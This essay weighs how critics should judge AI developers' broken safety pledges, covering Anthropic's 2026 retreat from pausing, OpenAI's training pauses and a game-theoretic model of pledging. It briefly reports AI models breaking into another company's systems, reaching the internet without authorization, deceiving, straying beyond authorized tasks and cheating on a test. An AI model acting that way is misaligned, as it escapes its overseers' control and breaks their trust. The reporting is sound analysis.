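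This closely resembles the complaint that Altman told recruits OpenAI would remain a pure nonprofit. Both accounts depend on memories of private conversations, and both leaders benefited from what their listeners believed. A critic who accepts one account and dismisses the other needs a better reason than a preference for Amodei. The evidence about Altman's assurance is perhaps slightly stronger, because programmers accepted lower pay, but the evidence about Amodei's includes investments, which are also a kind of reliance.

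### The 2026 retreat from pausing

Anthropic made its most important public promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023. The policy required stronger safeguards for more capable models. It also committed Anthropic to pausing training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them.

Critics had complained that in earlier revisions Anthropic dropped commitments to plan for pauses and to define each new level of safeguards before training models at the level below. They also objected that it had narrowed its protection against theft by insiders. These changes could be defended as details of a policy that Anthropic was still learning to write.

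The third version, in February 2026, made a more significant change. It replaced binding commitments that Anthropic would have had to keep even if other developers did not with recommendations for the whole industry. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic explicitly does not commit to following these recommendations alone, including the one about considering a pause. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) also reported that Anthropic had rolled back its promise to pause.

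Anthropic argued in its defense that the world may not be any safer if one developer stops while less careful ones carry on. That could well be true, but Anthropic could have seen it just as easily in 2023. A promise to pause is meant to withstand pressure from competitors, so this excuse is about as weak as OpenAI blaming its product teams' demand for chips.

Two things count in Anthropic's favor. It published the new version of its policy and gave its reasons, whereas OpenAI left its stop-and-assist clause on its website while publishing principles that omitted it. Anthropic's policy also had a procedure for revisions, so careful readers knew it could change. But if a company can revise a commitment whenever keeping it becomes burdensome, nobody should have relied on it much.

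One employee, who joined in 2021, had written down what would make them resign, including a severe or willful violation of the scaling policy and the abolition of the trust without a good replacement. Someone then asked why the February revision didn't count as a violation, and what would count if that didn't. A company that removes a rule through the proper procedure hasn't violated it, but the people who joined because of the rule have still lost what they were promised.

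Anthropic therefore faces an added charge too. The charge is serious because the promise to pause was meant for the most dangerous situation the company could imagine. It is less serious because Anthropic changed the policy openly, and because there is a lack of evidence that the company ever reached the point where the old policy would have required a pause.

### Were the critics consistent?

People who follow AI safety closely have mostly applied the same test to Anthropic as to OpenAI. One long critique of Anthropic examined its private assurances, board, lobbying and severance agreements, much as OpenAI's critics had done. It argued that employees should not trust the company unless its governance changed. Like OpenAI, Anthropic had used non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements. It publicly gave them up in July 2024, after the uproar over OpenAI's.

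Anthropic's lobbying record is more mixed than its critics suggest. They accuse it of trying to weaken safety bills in California and New York, but in September 2025 it publicly endorsed SB 53, a California law on frontier AI.

Another critic argued that Anthropic's founders had made AI more dangerous by speeding it up. They had scaled up the GPT models quickly while at OpenAI, then started a company that competed with it on capabilities. The critic thought each step had left the world so much less time to prepare that nothing Anthropic did later could make up for it.

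This argument is about the stakes, so it would apply even if Anthropic had never promised anything. It also counts against OpenAI, where Anthropic's founders did the earlier work.

The employee who had listed reasons to resign replied that they strongly disagreed with this second critique. They thought many of its factual claims were wrong, and found it too one-sided and uncharitable to say much more. The employee had access to a great deal of private information that outsiders haven't seen and so can't weigh. Another reader answered that if people who worry about AI stay away from frontier companies, the main effect is to leave the work to people who worry less. On that view, the small delay isn't worth it. An early investor, replying to a similar complaint, thought that Anthropic would have raised the money anyway, but was less sure whether having investors known for caring about safety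 had helped it recruit. People had almost the same argument about Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, and this one is no easier to settle.

The reviewers for the *AI Safety Index* were fairly even-handed. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause, and one reviewer complained of a "moving goalpost". The index recommends that Anthropic reverse its February change and restore the credibility of its commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also reported the retreat as an industry-wide problem.

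Anthropic still came first in the index, but that doesn't necessarily show favoritism. The overall grade covers six areas, and a weakened promise is only a small part of it. OpenAI benefits from the same method, as it came second despite its own disputed promises.

The clearer unfairness is in how much attention each company gets. As with OpenAI, many of Anthropic's critics know people who work there. Google DeepMind also weakened its commitment to pause, and the index asks it to reverse course, but Google has few former believers to feel betrayed. People expected little from xAI, so it seemed unsurprising when the company dropped its benefit status. These reactions may explain the uneven attention, but they don't justify it, because if a broken promise deserves criticism, it does so whether or not anyone is disappointed.

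### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

While most developers were weakening their promises to pause, OpenAI paused some of its work. In early August 2026 it slowed development of a model called Astra because of the model's hacking abilities, and told the White House in advance. Axios wrote that this might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models for that reason.

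On August 18 OpenAI announced the two-week pause in some reinforcement learning. It cited the Hugging Face break-in and preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*. The framework requires safeguards during development once a model reaches that level, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. So OpenAI was partly keeping an existing promise, and it acted before it was certain that the promise applied.

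The pause covered only reinforcement learning on the newest models that OpenAI meant to release, The Next Web reported, and the company used the time to strengthen its defenses and test them by attacking them. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described new rules that require monitoring tools to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they must stop the training run or test.

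Anthropic did not pause. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), it argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require a pause. If so, Anthropic had less need to pause, and pausing is a poor measure of which company is more careful. But outsiders mostly have to take Anthropic's word for this, and the company had withdrawn its own commitment to pause six months earlier.

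OpenAI stopped again from September 20 to October 1, this time halting training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now trains frontier models without a live internet connection. Its systems can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

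In late September OpenAI also scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October, as the Otago Daily Times reported in *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters. The Wall Street Journal also mentioned more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra, the model with the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test, came out in November. The delay may have helped, though one test can't show that.

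On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out what the company wants to require before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. The ideal is a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it can't yet make them as rigorous as those used by airlines and nuclear plants. This wording is more careful than the announcement of the compute pledge, and it gives critics much less to enforce.

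### Can later conduct repair trust?

These decisions deserve a good deal of credit because delaying a model when competitors are level or close behind loses customers and money, whereas publishing a principle costs almost nothing. OpenAI also acted alone, after the Future of Life Institute had complained in July that every company supported a pause only if others stopped at the same time. The institute's grades use evidence only up to early June, so they don't reflect what OpenAI did later that summer.

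Most of the changes followed failures at OpenAI. Its agents broke into another company's systems, and a research model reached the internet when it shouldn't have. Changing after a failure shows that a company has learned something, but taking precautions beforehand shows more care. OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of a change in attitude, because the company acted on a warning from its own tests before the public had used the model.

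It's also unclear how long the change will last. Axios reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework, most of which dated from 2023. Under the published version, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leaders can reject its advice, subject to oversight by the board's safety committee. The index recommends removing the leaders' power to overrule that group. Until that happens, the public depends heavily on the leaders' judgment and on their staying as cautious as they were in August and September.

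Even if the change lasts, it repairs only some of the damage. A man who failed to repay a loan from his brother may later become very careful about paying his rent. A new landlord then has good reason to trust him, but he still owes his brother the money. Similarly, a training pause makes it more believable that OpenAI will stop in an emergency, but it doesn't provide the compute that the Superalignment researchers were told to expect or show whether the stop-and-assist clause still applies. To repair that trust, OpenAI would have to deliver what it promised or account for any failure to do so.

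### Which kinds of higher standard survive

Of the four things people might mean by a higher standard, the comparison weakens the case for a higher bar the most. OpenAI's promises are not a reason to lower its grade from a C to an F, or to excuse xAI's F.

More scrutiny is still justified, but it should apply to every developer's promises. OpenAI should expect continued questions about its compute until July 2027. Anthropic should expect the same attention to what remains of its scaling policy, and Mistral and Z.ai should have to explain where their safety frameworks are.

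The added criticism of OpenAI also holds up, though OpenAI is no longer the only company to face such criticism. It has more to answer for than Google, Meta or xAI because it made larger and more unusual promises, and more people acted on them. The comparison with Anthropic is closer. OpenAI has been less open than Anthropic about the promises it failed to keep, but Anthropic withdrew a promise central to its reputation for safety.

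People should also trust a company less on matters where it has let others down. OpenAI's record gives little reason to trust a long-term pledge of resources unless it comes with published figures. Its conduct in August and September gives some reason to believe that it will stop work when its own systems get out of control. Anthropic has earned some trust through the information it publishes, but it has made any future promise to stop work while others continue harder to believe.

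The developers' ranking can change with the standard used, and the right standard depends on what someone needs to decide. A regulator choosing which developer to inspect first should worry more about xAI, which received a failing grade and whose model cheated in half of its runs, than about OpenAI's unkept assurances. A researcher considering a job because the company has promised her a large share of its chips should worry more about OpenAI.

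## Does punishing broken promises discourage developers from making them?

A researcher whom OpenAI recruited with a promise of chips has good reason to hold the company to it, but doing so may discourage other developers from making similar promises. If a developer that promises 20 percent of its chips and delivers 2 percent gets more blame than one that promises nothing and delivers 2 percent, a prudent executive may decide to promise nothing. The commenter who called OpenAI a heretic rather than an infidel noticed the same problem. Some companies already set climate targets without publicizing them, often because they fear accusations of hypocrisy. Environmentalists call this greenhushing.

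This objection holds even if OpenAI deserves all the blame it gets. Critics presumably want more alignment research and more honest companies, and they'll get neither if they mainly teach developers not to make promises.

### A small model of pledging

Imagine two developers that are each deciding whether to pledge compute to alignment. The numbers are invented, but they show when the objection holds.

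Either developer gains 10 in recruits and goodwill by making the pledge. The sincere developer wants to do much of the research anyway, so it loses only 5 by keeping the pledge. The insincere developer would lose 15, because it would have to take the chips from products it cares about more. A developer that breaks its pledge keeps the gain of 10 but suffers a penalty, *p*, in blame and lost trust. A developer that stays silent gets 0.

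The insincere developer will never keep the pledge, because it would end up 5 worse off than if it had said nothing. It may still make the pledge and break it, which is worth 10 − *p*. If *p* is above 10, it does better by staying silent.

The sincere developer has to worry about bad luck. Say there is a 30 percent chance that something outside its control, such as a chip shortage, prevents it from keeping its word. Its expected payoff from pledging is:

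0.7 × (10 − 5) + 0.3 × (10 − *p*) = 6.5 − 0.3*p*

This is positive until *p* reaches about 21.7. Four sizes of penalty give four different results, with each developer's payoff in brackets:

| Penalty | Sincere developer | Insincere developer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Pledges and breaks its word (6) | Pledges and breaks its word (6) |
| 8 | Pledges and usually keeps its word (4.1) | Pledges and breaks its word (2) |
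| 15 | Pledges and usually keeps its word (2) | Stays silent (0) |
| 25 | Stays silent (0) | Stays silent (0) |

At a penalty of 4, even the sincere developer breaks its pledge because the penalty is too small to deter it. Between 10 and 21.7, only the sincere developer pledges, so outsiders can infer from a pledge that the developer is sincere. Game theorists call this a separating equilibrium. Above 21.7, the penalty deters both developers from pledging.

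The objection is therefore right that extreme blame would discourage companies from making pledges. But if critics stopped blaming companies for breaking pledges, any company could make one whether or not it meant to keep it, and people could learn nothing from a pledge about what the company would do.

### Excuses, early notice and the cost of silence

In the model, critics treat every broken pledge alike, whatever the reason for it. In practice they can be more lenient with some failures than others, and it matters a lot which ones.

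If critics halve the penalty for anyone who claims bad luck, the insincere developer will claim it too and keep making empty pledges until *p* reaches 20. Accepting an excuse helps only if a sincere developer can prove it more easily than an insincere one can fake it. A company with a real chip shortage can show an outside auditor its orders and delivery dates, but one whose executives decided that the commitment had never been realistic has no comparable evidence.

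Early notice works better. Suppose a developer can admit well before the deadline that it will miss its target. It gives up half the gain, because recruits and the public stop believing in the pledge sooner, and critics halve the penalty in return. For the insincere developer this is worth 5 − 0.5*p*, which is still negative once *p* is above 10, so it has no reason to pledge. The sincere developer's expected payoff becomes 5 − 0.15*p*, which stays positive until *p* reaches about 33. Critics who go easier on companies that admit trouble early can therefore be quite harsh on those that don't without deterring sincere developers from pledging.

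Penalties can also deter the sincere developer before the insincere one. Suppose outsiders discover only 40 percent of the failures that a company hides, and the insincere developer hides all of its own. Its expected penalty is then 0.4*p*, so *p* has to exceed 25 before it stops pledging. The sincere developer reports its failures and always bears the full penalty, so it stops pledging at 21.7, and no level of blame deters only the insincere developer. Something like this can happen whenever critics attack the company that publishes a bad number and ignore the company that publishes none.

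The model also assumes that silence carries no penalty, but critics and customers could penalize any developer that has made no commitment. If that penalty is 3, the range of broken-pledge penalties at which only the sincere developer pledges rises and widens from 10–21.7 to 13–31.7. If the penalty for silence exceeds 5 and the penalty for a broken pledge exceeds 15, even the insincere developer does best by making the pledge and keeping it. This is a practical argument for the stakes-based standard, because a developer can't escape blame by staying silent if critics already demand serious alignment work from every company.

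A developer that fears blame may also choose vaguer language, describing its plans as expectations or aspirations, as OpenAI did several times in 2026. Such wording might reflect honest uncertainty or self-protection, and outsiders usually can't tell which. Vagueness is probably a more common response to criticism than silence, since a company can still get some of the goodwill a promise would bring while giving critics very little to check.

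### How people judge broken claims

Psychologists have tested one of the objection's assumptions, that people judge someone who falsely claims to be virtuous more harshly than someone who behaves the same way and says nothing.

Jillian Jordan and three colleagues at Yale ran five experiments on hypocrisy for *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017). In the first, 619 people read about characters such as a student who might cheat on a chemistry exam. Participants thought better of a character who condemned the bad behavior, but only when they had no direct information about how that character behaved. Condemning the behavior also improved a character's reputation more than denying having done it, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*.

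The third experiment comes closest to the complaint about OpenAI. Each character did something wrong in private, such as downloading music illegally. Beforehand, some had condemned the practice (the hypocrites), some had said they didn't do it (the liars), and some had said nothing. The 451 participants rated how good, honest and likable the characters were on sliding scales. Hypocrites averaged about 32, liars 36 and silent wrongdoers 45. In a replication with 338 people, the gap between hypocrites and silent wrongdoers was about the same, but the small gap between hypocrites and liars was no longer statistically significant.

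So people do seem to judge silence more mildly. But in the fourth experiment, people who condemned a practice and admitted that they sometimes did it themselves were rated no worse than people who did it and kept quiet. Admitting to an unrelated misdeed didn't help in the fifth experiment, so participants were forgiving people for correcting the specific false impression, not just for being humble.

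If people judge companies the same way, a developer could keep making promises and avoid most of the extra blame by saying how it might fall short when it makes a pledge, and saying so again when it does. Researchers writing for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, similarly advise people who change their minds to explain the arguments that persuaded them, so that the contradiction is less surprising. OpenAI could have done this for the compute pledge in a paragraph. However, the experiments used very short stories about strangers who made claims about right and wrong, rather than promises to do something for anyone.

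Excuses may not work as well for a company like OpenAI. Dong and colleagues (2021) found that people judge competent hypocrites more severely, even when their competence has nothing to do with the hypocrisy, because they assume that a capable person meant to do what they did. A small startup that misses a compute target may get away with saying it planned badly, but people will find that harder to believe from a company that builds some of the world's most capable AI.

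Ayelet Gneezy and Nicholas Epley studied promises in 2014. In one experiment, described by Chicago Booth, 60 undergraduates could earn money by solving up to 40 puzzles, but didn't have time to do them all. A volunteer promised each student to solve 10 of them. The researchers had some volunteers solve 10 and others solve only 5 or as many as 15.

The students rated their happiness on a scale from −5 to 5. Chicago Booth Review's *Why businesses should work to keep their promises* gives approximate averages of −3 for a broken promise, 4 for a kept one and 3 for an exceeded one. Ratings were therefore about seven points lower when the promise was broken than when it was kept, and exceeding it did not raise them. The students didn't notice that the volunteers who solved 15 had worked harder. Likewise, people who imagined getting better concert seats than they had paid for were no more satisfied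 than people who imagined getting the seats they expected.

Big Think's *Why you should be skeptical of a new study* objected that the tasks were artificial. The puzzles consisted of counting zeros in tables of numbers, and few people would feel deeply grateful to a stranger for counting extra zeros. The objection is fair, but it mostly concerns exceeded promises and gives little reason to doubt that people resent broken ones.

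If the results apply to companies, a developer that expects to spend 10 percent of its compute on alignment has a reason to promise no more than that, and perhaps to promise nothing. Gneezy told Time that people are happier when someone exceeds their expectations, but not when someone exceeds a promise. A developer that spent 10 percent without promising anything might therefore please people, while one that did the same research after promising 20 percent would disappoint them.

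Blaming companies for broken promises has that drawback, and it may have another, because promises also change what people do. In *Promises on the go*, researchers gave students at a German university cafeteria 4 euros. Of those who had promised to pay back at least half, 63 percent did so, although they could expect no penalty for keeping the money. In a group that chose whether to return money without promising anything, only 22 percent did. A company with investors and quarterly budgets may feel less bound by its word than a student does. Still, if promises make people even somewhat more likely to act, critics who frighten companies out of making them lose that effect as well as a source of information.

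### A good reputation can cost a company more

Studies of companies mostly agree that admired firms are punished more when they are caught doing something wrong. Rhee and Haunschild studied US car recalls from 1975 to 1999 in *The Liability of Good Reputation* (2006) and found that the market punished highly regarded carmakers more than others. Carmakers suffered less if they had a specialized identity or few equally well-regarded substitutes. OpenAI has neither advantage, since a customer who stops trusting it can easily switch to Anthropic or Google. But a customer who wants a good chatbot probably doesn't care much about a compute pledge from 2023, so the comparison fits OpenAI's researchers better than its customers.

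Rhee's (2009) study *Does Reputation Contribute to Reducing Organizational Errors?* found that carmakers with middling reputations were the worst at reducing defects. Rhee had expected firms with very good or very bad reputations to have stronger motives to learn. The finding is mildly encouraging for critics, because it suggests that a company with a good reputation to lose may work harder to deserve it.

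Activists also seem to target companies that claim to be good. King and McDonnell (2015), in *Good Firms, Good Targets*, found that companies that tried to build a responsible image were more likely to be boycotted. They measured image-building partly by counting a company's announcements of good works in the six months before a boycott. Sharon Gilad, who reviewed an earlier version for Jotwell, found the result troubling because irresponsible firms come under little pressure to improve. She allowed that activists might instead have seen through announcements that revealed little about how the companies really behaved.

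McDonnell and King's later study of juries, *Order in the Court* (2018), is the most useful one for the argument about OpenAI because it separates deciding whether a company did wrong from deciding how severely to punish it. The study examined more than 500 employment discrimination suits against large American companies, comparing companies whose prestige was one standard deviation above average with those one standard deviation below. Juries were about 10 percent less likely to find the more prestigious companies liable. But when they did find a company liable, the predicted punitive damages were about $3.1 million for a more prestigious company and $1.3 million for a less prestigious one.

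A company's reputation as a good employer didn't protect it from being found liable, and it made the punishment worse. Predicted damages were about $3.6 million for companies with a strong reputation and $1.3 million for those with a weak one. A developer known for its safety promises could be in a similar position. But juries gave smaller punitive awards against companies that had faced discrimination suits before, according to Kellogg Insight's *Juries Treat Prestigious Companies Differently in Employment Discrimination Suits* (2018). People may get used to a company's bad behavior, which would perversely reward developers for breaking promises often.

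The jury results suggest that OpenAI will get some benefit of the doubt on its compute pledge as long as nobody can prove a breach, but could face a severe reaction if someone does. This gives it a motive to keep its figures private. Carmakers have a similar motive to delay recalls. Carlist.my's *Study Shows Manufacturers Delay Recalls Until They Can Do It Together* reported that they tend to announce recalls in clusters, and that the stock market penalty can be as much as 67 percent larger for the first company than for those that follow. If critics reserve their anger for the first company to admit a problem, the others have a good reason to wait.

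These studies show that companies have something to fear, but not that fear makes them go quiet. The best evidence suggests that criticized companies say more. *Keeping up Appearances* (McDonnell and King, 2013) looked at 221 companies that had been boycotted and found that they made more public claims about their good works afterwards. Highly reputable companies also increased their charitable giving by up to 30 percent, according to Georgetown University's *Boycotts Convince Highly Reputable Companies to Increase Giving*. Some of this was surely publicity, and announcing a donation is much safer than promising a fifth of your computing power. But these findings make it doubtful that criticism reliably silences companies.

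The AI industry offers only a few cases, and they are hard to interpret. Anthropic didn't cite harsh critics as its reason for weakening its commitment to pause. After two years of criticism over its compute pledge, OpenAI still published a lot about safety in the summer of 2026, although in cautious terms. If blame were already harsh enough to silence sincere developers, OpenAI would probably have said much less.

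### ExxonMobil's imaginary statement

In a 2023 response to OpenAI's post *Planning for AGI and beyond*, the blogger Scott Alexander offered a way to think about how much credit to give a company for saying the right things.

He asked readers to imagine that ExxonMobil publishes a wonderful statement on climate change. The company has consulted leading environmentalists and promises, with firm commitments, to do everything they recommend once climate change starts to be a real threat. An environmentalist would be pleased at first, but would then wonder why the company thinks the threat lies in the future and whether it plans to keep pumping oil until then. She might suspect it of lying, or fear that even if it were sincere, it would always find a reason to wait a little longer.

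Some readers thought the analogy was unfair. Burning oil does harm today, whereas a chatbot in 2023 wasn't about to kill everyone, so a developer could carry on as normal for now and plan to be much more careful later without contradicting itself. That's a good reply to the charge of hypocrisy, but it doesn't fully answer Alexander, who thought OpenAI was already doing harm by speeding up AI and leaving less time to prepare. A developer that waits for an obvious danger point also has to recognize it just when it would have the most to lose by stopping, and the stop-and-assist clause has the same weakness.

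Alexander concluded that people should thank OpenAI, help it carry out its commitments and hold it to them, while preparing for a possible betrayal. He wrote that some of them were "enforceable in the court of public opinion" and that other laboratories might copy them. In the model's terms, he wanted to let OpenAI gain from making the pledge and to keep a penalty ready in case it broke the pledge. He wouldn't have given it credit in advance for being careful.

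### Is Meta's plain message better?

Another critic, who had lost patience with OpenAI's statements, argued in 2024 that the company was telling different audiences inconsistent things. It wanted recruits to believe that it would probably build transformative AI, and the public to believe that it wasn't making anything dangerous. It presented its nonprofit structure as a guarantee of public benefit, while assuring investors that the structure wouldn't get in their way. The critic thought Meta's position was clearer: AI wouldn't be transformative, safety work wouldn't make much difference, and the company would concentrate on profit. The critic placed Anthropic between the two, finding its message strange but more coherent than OpenAI's.

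The critic advised ignoring what OpenAI said and looking at its actions, which were about what one would expect from any fast-growing technology startup.

Readers objected that the post contained almost no quotations, and the critic agreed that it needed them. One pointed out that OpenAI had publicly acknowledged that its work could be dangerous, describing the risks as existential. Another distinguished an executive who emphasizes different parts of a complicated view to different people from one who says whatever suits the audience. Both can look inconsistent from outside, but only the second is clearly dishonest. The critic's summary of Meta's position was also a paraphrase. Meta has made some safety commitments, so it isn't a pure case of a company that promises nothing.

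Even so, it is useful when a company doesn't pretend to put safety first. A worried researcher knows not to join it for the sake of safety, and a legislator won't assume that it is regulating itself. But this honesty helps only people who can act on it. Someone who lives near a factory gains little from knowing that its owner doesn't care about leaks. Anyone who preferred Meta for its frankness would also be choosing the company that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers graded lower than OpenAI on existential safety.

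Listeners also don't judge the two companies neutrally. People more readily accuse enemies than allies of hypocrisy, according to London Business School's *What drives disagreement about moral hypocrisy?* (2024). Whether people hear Altman's changes of emphasis as lies or as learning from experience will tend to depend on whether they already like him.

### False reassurance against something to enforce

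A pledge may falsely reassure people before the company breaks it, which is a reason to prefer silence. But a pledge also gives people something specific to question the company about later. In 2024, five senators could ask OpenAI about a specific percentage because it had published one, while they had no comparable number to ask Meta about.

How these balance depends on how often companies keep their pledges and how much damage the broken ones do. Suppose that half of all developers are sincere, that a kept pledge is worth 8 to the public and that a broken one does 4 units of harm. The earlier model then gives these averages per developer:

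- With a penalty of 8, every developer pledges but only 35 percent keep their word, so the public gains just 0.2.
- With a penalty of 15, half of them pledge and 70 percent of those keep their word, so the public gains 2.2.
- With a penalty of 25, nobody pledges and the public gains nothing.

Moderate blame gives the best result here unless false reassurance is too dangerous. With a penalty of 15, the public would be better off without any pledges if each broken one did more than about 19 units of harm. Someone who believes a false sense of security about superintelligence could contribute to a catastrophe might well put the harm higher than that. On that view, even a sincere developer shouldn't make a pledge that nobody can check until it's too late.

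Regular progress figures would reduce the danger, because people who learn after six months that a company is behind have time to change their plans. A pledge with published progress is therefore worth encouraging even on fairly gloomy assumptions, but one like OpenAI's, which outsiders have been unable to check for more than three years, is much harder to defend. Critics could be gentler on a company that reports 8 percent against a target of 20 percent than on one that won't give a number, and they could also ask companies that never made a pledge for their numbers.

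The objection that punishing broken promises discourages developers from making them is strongest against critics who want to hold OpenAI to a higher standard in everything it does. If one broken pledge about compute makes every later mistake count double, the total penalty for promising could easily deter a sincere developer. A separate charge for breaking the pledge limits the penalty to the pledge itself, and a company can reduce that penalty by giving notice, explaining what went wrong and delivering what it still can.
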